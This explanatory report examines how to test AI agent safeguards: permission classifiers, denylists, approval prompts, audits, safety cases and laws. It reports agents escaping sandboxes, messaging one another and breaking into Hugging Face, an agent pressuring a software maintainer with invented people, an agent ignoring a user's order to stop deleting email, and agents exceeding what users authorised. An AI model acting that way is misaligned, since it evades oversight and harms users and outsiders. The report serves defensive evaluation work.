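| Harmless actions blocked, from employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from employees' real use | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second check removed most of the false blocks but also increased the number of misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

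The 17% figure is about nine misses out of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later, so the set can't include actions that nobody noticed.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, got a far worse result than Anthropic's on tasks that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different workload and don't consider the two contradictory. Their test dates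 from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the files and destinations involved.

On the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, auto mode did much better than people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed. Adding their review to the classifier would have lowered the overall miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, so a prompt on top of the classifier would have been close to decorative in that setting.

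The result may not apply to people who review carefully. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Another of Anthropic's results is weak evidence for auto mode. The testing company Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that the agents read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. Auto mode can have lowered the rate by at most 0.09 percentage points, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of the protection in that test.

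### Denylists in public projects

Many users also give their coding agent a denylist of commands. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 of these lists, containing 13,332 rules, from projects on GitHub. They found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists did not fully block the operation they were apparently written to block.

The two percentages describe different file operations. Chen and Lin studied seven operations separately: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, changing its permissions, and changing its owner. For each operation, they took the lists that blocked at least one command that could perform it and counted how many left another available. The proportion was 69.0% for the operation that the lists covered best and 98.6% for the one they covered worst.

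Chen and Lin judged commands by their effects rather than their names. They ran each one in a sandbox with specially prepared files and checked what had changed, such as whether a command that was supposed to delete a file had done so. This makes the individual gaps convincing, at least on the standard Linux system they used. They may have missed some gaps, in which case the true percentages are higher. The study leaves out operations that don't primarily affect files, such as sending data over a network.

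The developers' intentions are less certain. Chen and Lin assume that if a list blocks at least one command for an operation, it is meant to block the whole operation. But a developer might ban one command because an agent once misused it, without meaning to ban every command with the same effect. Some gaps seem deliberate. Commands that could perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one, perhaps because developers wanted to keep the versatile ones available for legitimate work.

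The study also assumes a strong attacker who knows the whole denylist and can choose the commands that the agent proposes. Such an attacker needs only one gap to perform the operation. The lists may do better against accidents, because for most of the operations they were more likely to include the common commands, which a confused agent would probably use.

The harness usually refers a command that isn't on the denylist to the user or to a model-based judge, so the command doesn't necessarily run. Chen and Lin give little weight to the user's review, citing the 93% approval rate, and call the denylist the load-bearing part of the system. The approval rate doesn't support that conclusion. Anthropic's finding that testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands is better evidence for it, though it doesn't cover the judge.

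On average, a denylist would need 217 more commands to block file reading fully, 54 to block deletion and three to block permission changes. Fully blocking every operation that a list already blocked in part would take 180 more commands on average and as many as 603. That average is lower than the one for reading, presumably because many lists don't try to block reading.

Professional developers leave gaps too. Auto mode has a built-in list of commands that must go to the classifier even if the user's settings allow them. Chen and Lin found that the list was missing an entry. Anthropic had already written that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". These results support Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is allowed and refuse the rest.

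### What stopped the harm in three incidents

An incident can show which safeguards were present when something went wrong and which made a difference. Yan briefly recounts the simplest case. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Both her safeguard and her attempt to intervene were instructions to the model. A check in ordinary code could have blocked the first deletion until she approved it.

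The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had stronger safeguards in its July 2026 test, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says that virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and that no agent tried to break out. The virtual machines didn't protect outsiders, because the agents had internet access.

In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. This refusal was a safeguard that AISI had neither planned nor controlled. AISI's own general-purpose security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system only after the unsanctioned actions had begun, up to three days earlier, and staff then shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI concluded that the margin had been narrow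 in several cases and had depended on human vigilance.

The maintainer succeeded where most of Anthropic's testers had failed, but he was examining a stranger's proposal for his own project, while the testers were answering one of many routine prompts. Human review can evidently be load-bearing in some settings and nearly decorative in others.

In the OpenAI incident, a safeguard detected the problem but people let the activity continue. OpenAI's technical report describes tests of hacking ability that ran with sandboxes, network restrictions and security monitoring, but without the filters, instructions and automatic reviewer used in its products. The agents used the shared software-package service to get around the network restrictions and to leave messages for one another.

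On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to one of the tests but let the test continue. After the package service failed on 4 July, they found that agents had taken control of it. They removed the agents' access, closed the known routes and restarted the tests. On 8 July agents got out again through a different flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

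A further alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. By then Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own, announced it and replaced some of the stolen credentials. OpenAI's monitoring limited further activity but didn't prevent the intrusion. An earlier response might have prevented it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but that the leaders handling the July response didn't know how significant this was.

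OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, which had been missing during the incident, on the incident's records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is useful evidence, but it shows only that the reviewer would have raised an alarm. The agents might have tried something else after a block, and staff might again have let the test continue after an alert. OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT.

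### How to read a log of blocks

A log can be valuable after an incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. Using a log to show that a safeguard prevents harm is much harder.

Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But false blocks alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session of 26 harmless actions is

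$$1 - 0.996^{26} \approx 10\%.$$

Gusto could therefore see blocks in a tenth of its sessions even if its agents never tried anything harmful.

False blocks can outnumber correct ones when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones, the error rates Anthropic first reported. In a million actions, it would correctly block about 830 and wrongly block about 4,000, so only about 17% of the blocks in the log would be correct.

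The number of correct blocks can overstate the harm prevented. An agent that tries four versions of the same forbidden action produces four blocks, and if a fifth version gets through, the safeguard has prevented nothing. Another safeguard might also have stopped the action. Examining individual blocks is more informative than counting them. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. This is good evidence that auto mode prevented one leak, provided nothing else would have stopped it, but it doesn't show how often such leaks occur.

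An empty log is just as ambiguous. If agents take $N$ actions, a share $h$ of them is harmful, a share $m$ of the harmful ones passes through the safeguard and the safeguard stops a share $d$ of those, the expected number of correct blocks is

$$N \times h \times m \times d.$$

A safeguard will record zero refusals if the agents attempt no harm, if the harmful actions all take another route, or if the safeguard is broken. An airline whose gate has refused nothing for a year can't tell from the log which of these is true. It could check whether the gate still works by sending it a forbidden request in a test account, the kind of positive control Jing used.

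False blocks also provide a rough check on whether a classifier is running. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, 10,000 such actions should produce about 40 false blocks, so a log with none would suggest that it isn't running. A gate made of fixed rules might produce none even when it is working.

Incident counts also rarely come with a denominator. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 28% of the reports involved users who had given up individual approval. Whether that share is high depends on how many people work without prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of sessions start with permission checks off. If both percentages described the same users, incidents would be about as common in those sessions as in others, and turning off the prompts would seem to make little difference. But the percentages come from different groups of users, so they don't show whether prompts prevent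 incidents or make little difference.

A percentage can mislead if it has the wrong denominator. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Comparing the two modes also requires knowing how often each kind of session is flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the harmful sessions found would be 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also choose their own mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

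AISI did report the total number of runs. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The runs weren't independent, though, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. The 8% is also a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would behave this way, because the runs had open internet access and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off.

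## What auditors, standards and laws accept as proof

Customers, insurers and regulators usually can't run experiments on a company's AI agent, so they rely on audits, certificates and published documents. How much these prove depends on the evidence behind them. Financial auditors have long had to judge whether companies' measures against error and fraud work, so they have detailed rules about such evidence.

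### Design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its *AS 2201* is the US standard for auditing a public company's controls over its financial reporting. A control is a measure meant to prevent or detect errors or fraud, such as a second signature on large payments. An agent's safeguards are controls in much the same sense.

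A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its aim when people with the right authority and skills operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it runs as designed in practice and its operators have that authority and those skills. Suppose the airline's agent proposes cancellations and a staff member must confirm each one. The design may be sound if the screen shows whose booking it is and staff can refuse. The control still fails in operation if the night shift confirms every cancellation without reading it.

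Many software companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually a few months to a year. Type 2 is better evidence, but a buyer still has to check which controls the report covers, because a company could reliably remove former employees' passwords and still have no control over what its agent does.

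The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. They apply to the airline's policy gate as follows, from weakest to strongest:

| Procedure | Applied to the gate | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the engineers whether the gate refuses booking changes | The engineers may be wrong |
| Observation | Watch the gate handle live requests | Nobody may attempt a change that day |
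| Inspection | Read the gate's rules and its log | Some requests may take another route |
| Re-performance | Send the gate a booking change from a test account | The agent's login may already prevent changes |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Testing a control more extensively or over a longer period produces more evidence.

Samples of past records are weak evidence of how an agent's safeguard treats harmful requests when such requests are rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 60 recorded actions has only about a 6% chance of including a harmful one. The auditor would mostly learn how the safeguard treats harmless requests, and so has to submit harmful ones to test how it responds.

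The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body that represents auditors, warns that checking that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. It says auditors should instead look at what the reviewer did to find and investigate anything unusual, and at what the reviewer concluded. For an AI agent's approval prompts, the equivalent evidence would be records of what users saw, which requests they questioned and why they refused some of them.

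The PCAOB also accepts that proving a control works usually takes more evidence than proving it doesn't. One cancellation of a stranger's flight shows that the airline's safeguards can fail, but a model-based judge that correctly refuses 25 times could still have a failure rate of up to 11%. A control can count as effective despite an occasional failure. That is reasonable for invoices, where a later check may catch the error, but it may be too lenient for an agent that can delete a database.

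Under the standard, automated controls generally carry less risk than manual ones if the company controls its computer systems well. This makes more sense for a gate made of fixed rules, which treats the same request the same way each time, than for a model-based judge. The judge's answers can vary, and its provider may replace the model, as happened during Yang's tests. When a company replaces a control, the auditor can rely on the new one only after it has run for long enough to test. Jing tracks such changes by giving each published result for the policy gate a fingerprint computed from the gate's seven files, so a reader can tell which version produced it.

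A safeguard can pass both of the auditor's tests and still be decorative, as the airline's gate is when the agent's login can only read bookings. The PCAOB doesn't require auditors to test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an aim, because auditors give an opinion on the company's controls as a whole. An auditor who has tested the login can therefore skip testing the gate. This saves work, but the airline then can't learn from the audit whether it would be safe to remove the login.

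The auditors' approach to near misses applies better to AI agents. Auditors judge how serious a deficiency is by whether it could reasonably lead to a significant error and how large that error could be, even if none has happened yet. They would judge the developers in Salomon and colleagues' example no more leniently just because their agents happened to delete only temporary tables.

### Examine, interview and test

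Assessors of US government computer systems use a similar guide, Special Publication 800-53A, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), NIST's announcement of a draft of the current edition, states that assessments should determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. It adds that assessments "are not about checklists" or about producing paperwork to pass an audit.

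*800-53a*, an online copy of the guide, defines three assessment methods. Examining means studying documents, mechanisms or activities, and interviewing means discussing them with people. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen.

Each method could expose some decorative safeguards. An assessor who examines the agent's setup might find that the rule against booking changes is only a sentence in the instructions. In an interview, an engineer might admit that the team turned off approval prompts months ago. A test could show that the gate no longer blocks anything, even though its documents are in order and its engineers believe it works.

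However, this kind of test doesn't require the assessor to remove the safeguard, so a working gate will pass even if it only duplicates the read-only login. The guide's third criterion, that a control should produce the desired outcome, is a good reason to repeat the test without the gate, but an assessor could also take "outcome" to mean only that the gate refused the request.

The amount of testing also varies. NIST allows assessors to apply each method at different levels of depth and coverage, and the lowest level uses a basic representative sample. In the abstract of the final edition, Pillitteri describes the procedures as easy to tailor to an organisation's tolerance for risk. This flexibility keeps assessments affordable, but two companies can both truthfully report an 800-53A assessment when one assessor sent the gate a single request and the other spent a month looking for ways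 around it.

### What AI security standards require

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, from the non-profit software security community OWASP, contains 191 requirements, each meant to be "verifiable, testable, and implementable". Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, level 2 to those that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 to those that need protection against sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems, which would include the airline's agent.

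One requirement directly concerns the difference between a rule in the instructions and a rule in code. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, an April 2026 draft chapter, requires that access decisions be enforced by "application logic or a policy engine, never by the AI model itself". Nothing the model writes, such as a statement that the user has permission, may override the check. Jing cites the requirement as control C9.5.3 of version 1.0; in the draft it was a level 2 requirement with a different number.

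An experiment by Jing illustrates why the requirement exists. Jing gave models 99 commands that the policy gate refuses and asked whether to execute each one, refer it to a person or refuse it. Three models, reached through an outside service and labelled as Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, chose immediate execution for 24.2%, 4.0% and 52.5% of the commands respectively. Most of their other answers were referrals, so a careful reviewer might still have stopped many of those commands. The gate's perfect record is not evidence that it works well, because Jing selected commands that it refuses. Some of the models' answers also changed when Jing rewrote the same case for a different operating system, which is a good reason not to let a model make the final decision about access.

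An auditor could check whether the airline meets the requirement by tracing a booking change through the code to the component that decides whether it goes ahead. A stronger check would make the model output a claim that a forbidden change is permitted, then confirm that the gate still refuses it. The auditor would also need to look for routes that bypass the gate. Jing's ablation goes beyond the requirement because it measures the gate's effect. Connecting the gate reduced the number of successful harmful scripts from 25 to zero.

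A system can meet the requirement without preventing any harm. A policy engine that allows every booking change would comply, because code, not the model, would make the decisions. A system that left access decisions to a classifier like the one in Claude Code's auto mode would not comply, even though that classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The requirement is still worth having, because code can enforce a clear access rule every time and a classifier can't. But since it covers only the kind of mechanism, an auditor needs separate evidence of how much harm the mechanism prevents.

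The draft chapter treats approval prompts similarly. Its six requirements on the subject include these:

- the system must block irreversible actions until a person approves them
- the prompt must show the complete action, without shortening it
- each approval must apply only to the exact action shown
- nobody can use the same approval twice
- an approval expires after a set time

These requirements would prevent some real failures, such as an agent changing an action after the user has approved it. Jing's gate guards against this by creating a single-use credential for each approval, tied to the command, its arguments, and the identity and contents of the files involved, so an altered or repeated request fails. But none of the six requires measuring whether people refuse harmful requests. A product could meet them all even if its reviewers did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who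 refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

The draft rarely requires tests explicitly. One requirement calls for security tests to confirm that the agent stops safely when it enters a runaway loop or exhausts its budget. Another calls for tested ways to undo actions where possible. Both are at level 3, so an airline aiming for level 2 could leave them out. Auditors can test the other requirements too, and OWASP publishes a companion guide with concrete audit steps and the evidence to collect for each one.

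NIST's work on agents is less complete. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the US government's catalogue of security controls to AI. "Super intelligence" has been the government's official term for AI since an executive order of September 2026. NIST lists single agents and groups of agents among the project's proposed uses, but the only outline it has posted covers predictive AI, such as systems that estimate risks. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy should give auditors a shared vocabulary for stating which attacks a test covered, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

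*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the most direct official advice on testing safeguards. It recommends that organisations use both people and AI systems to test and attack their control measures before deploying them, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Other practices cover checking the monitors themselves and verifying containment before restarting agents after an incident. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after closing the known escape routes, and the agents got out again through a different one.

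The ten practices are voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI model tests. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. NIST, NSA and CISA define the incidents covered as significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. This definition excludes cases where an agent follows a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, so a company that tested only for these incidents would need separate tests against outside attackers.

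Audit guidelines sometimes accept records of testing as proof. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that sets security standards for cloud services, tells auditors in its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* to look for records of red teaming or similar tests by independent specialists. Auditors must also confirm that independent audits take place at least every 12 months, with further audits after significant changes. A record proves that somebody ran a test, but its value as evidence depends on which attacks the specialists tried, which succeeded and whether anyone fixed the weaknesses they exposed. An auditor therefore also needs to read the results.

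### Safety cases

A safety case connects such evidence to a conclusion. It starts with a claim, such as "this agent cannot change a stranger's booking", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with tests or analysis. An auditor can then question the reasoning as well as the individual tests.

Google DeepMind's safety case, which argues that its models lack the abilities needed to deceive their developers, has this structure. Outside reviewers objected that the tests of a model's awareness of its own situation might not cover all of that ability. Their objection concerned a step in the argument rather than a test result, so a table of test scores would have hidden the gap that the safety case made visible.

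The main criticism, which Haddon-Cave made after the Nimrod accident, is that a team asked to argue that its system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence.

Sion and April propose an arrangement that might reduce the problem in software written by AI agents. Before anyone writes the program, a person approves a "verification contract" that states what the program must guarantee and what evidence will count, so the builder can't later change the claims to match what it built. A separate verifier, which keeps its tests secret, then collects the evidence and reports each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified. The verifier doesn't repair the program, because fixing faults would give it the same interest in a good result as the builder.

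The example is a service that stores documents, where users may read only their own. The required evidence includes tests with many sequences of requests, attempts with unusual document names, and proof that the tests detect every mutant of the permission checks. The contract also records as an open question whether an administrator may read everything. In the accompanying sample report, the verifier confirms the rule about documents but finds that a repeated payment request can charge a customer twice. It lists repeated requests across several servers as not verified and recommends blocking the release.

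A report in this form is hard to mistake for a general assurance that the system is safe. Sion and April also reject a single trust score, because nobody has established how to combine such different kinds of evidence. The contract and report are only illustrations. Their experiment compared tests by different verifiers and produced neither document, so it provides no evidence that contracts improve release decisions. A contract also can't help if its writers forget a requirement, although a second reader may spot a missing line more easily in a contract than in a large program.

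### Which published claims outsiders can test

Most buyers never see a safety case, but they can usually read a system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safety results. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) investigated how many of the safety claims in these documents an outsider can test. They took the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded, and identified 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias.

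Only 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by sending the model prompts and reading its replies. Most of the others concerned the model's internal workings or evaluations that an outsider couldn't repeat. The researchers then checked the 29 against 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, an existing set of harmful requests. Seventeen claims, or 30% of the original 56, had at least one relevant prompt. A refusal would count as the right behaviour for only nine of those 17, so the benchmark could directly contradict only those nine.

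The wording of a claim determines what could refute it. One system card stated that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a harmful reply, however worrying, would not refute that claim. Testing a claim about bias can also require more careful judgement than checking whether the model refused.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Moshood and colleagues then reworded the prompts in seven ways, producing 1,836 variants, and looked for cases in which a model refused the original but complied with a variant. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 (6.1%). In the others, the rewording had changed the request's harmful purpose or the model hadn't actually complied. An auditor who relied on the classifiers would have reported about 16 times as many failures as the reviewers confirmed.

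The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims. In one, a model that had refused to list slurs against one ethnic group listed slurs against another when the request was reworded, and did so again in four repeat attempts. This refutes a claim that the model never produces such output, but it doesn't show that failures are common. If both models received every variant, the 19 cases are about 0.5% of the replies. Moshood and colleagues record the remaining claims only as having no observed counterexample, which doesn't prove them.

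The study covers how models answer questions, not how agents use tools, so its 30% figure can't be applied to agent safeguards. Agents may also be harder to check from outside. If a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a stranger's flight and it refuses, the customer can't tell whether the model, the gate or the read-only login prevented the cancellation.

### The laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will similarly require them to publish a framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

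None of the three laws prescribes a test of an individual agent safeguard. They target companies that develop the most powerful models and the severe harms those models could cause, so an airline that buys access to a model would not have to publish a framework. A developer could comply fully while one of its products has an approval prompt that hardly anyone reads. The laws may still produce useful evidence. An incident report can show that a safeguard failed, and auditors can compare a company's practice with the promises in its published framework.

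The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring that safeguards have an effect. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems in use, including being able to intervene or stop them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Those uses include hiring and credit decisions, but probably not an airline's help page.

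The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the human overseer must catch, so a company could offer a completed checklist as evidence of effective oversight instead of testing how many planted mistakes the overseer catches.

### The case for outside auditors

An outside auditor is less likely to share the developer's assumptions or to want a particular result. Sion and April adapt three kinds of independence from an engineering standard for checking critical software. A technically independent verifier doesn't share the developer's reasoning or tests. A managerially independent one doesn't take orders from the developer, and one with independent incentives gains nothing if the product passes. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be technically independent without having independent incentives.

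Outsiders can also use tests that the developer hasn't seen. Once a set of tests is known, developers or their AI agents may adjust the product until it passes. Sion and April measure the resulting exaggeration as an evaluation gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{eval}} = P(\text{pass visible tests}) - P(\text{pass hidden tests}).$$

If 98% of products passed a published list of forbidden requests but only 70% passed a hidden one based on the same rules, the gap would be 28 percentage points. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. Two audit firms working independently could still miss the same problems if they use the same benchmark or the same model as a judge. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs.

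The biggest obstacle is limited access. An auditor who can only send prompts can't test claims about internal safeguards, which helps explain why so many of the claims that Moshood and colleagues found could not be checked. METR found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, a system that customers never see. An auditor who tests through a third party may not even know what they have tested. Jing could not confirm that the three models behind the outside service matched their labels, and 114 of 7,065 saved replies contained material that was not in Jing's requests. Jing therefore treats the results as a snapshot of that service, not as facts about the named models.

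Developers have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. The details of a monitor would help an attacker, and giving an auditor a login account creates one more that an intruder could steal. Confidentiality agreements and supervised visits reduce these risks but make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's conclusions.

Thorough tests also cost money, and a new model can make their results out of date. One benchmark run cost Hong and colleagues about $80. At that price, testing all 32 combinations of five safeguards three times each would cost about $7,700. Repeating this after monthly updates would cost about $92,000 a year, excluding the labor to design the tests and check the results. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small company might spend less by giving its agent fewer permissions.

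Auditors can keep costs down by concentrating on the most dangerous actions. The PCAOB requires more evidence where a control is more likely to fail or its failure would do more damage. The aviation software standard DO-178C, which Sion and April cite, requires more checking, and more independent checking, for more critical software. For the airline, an agent that only looks up baggage rules might need no more than an internal check of its login. An agent that can issue refunds or cancel flights would justify paying an outsider to try to make it do either wrongly.
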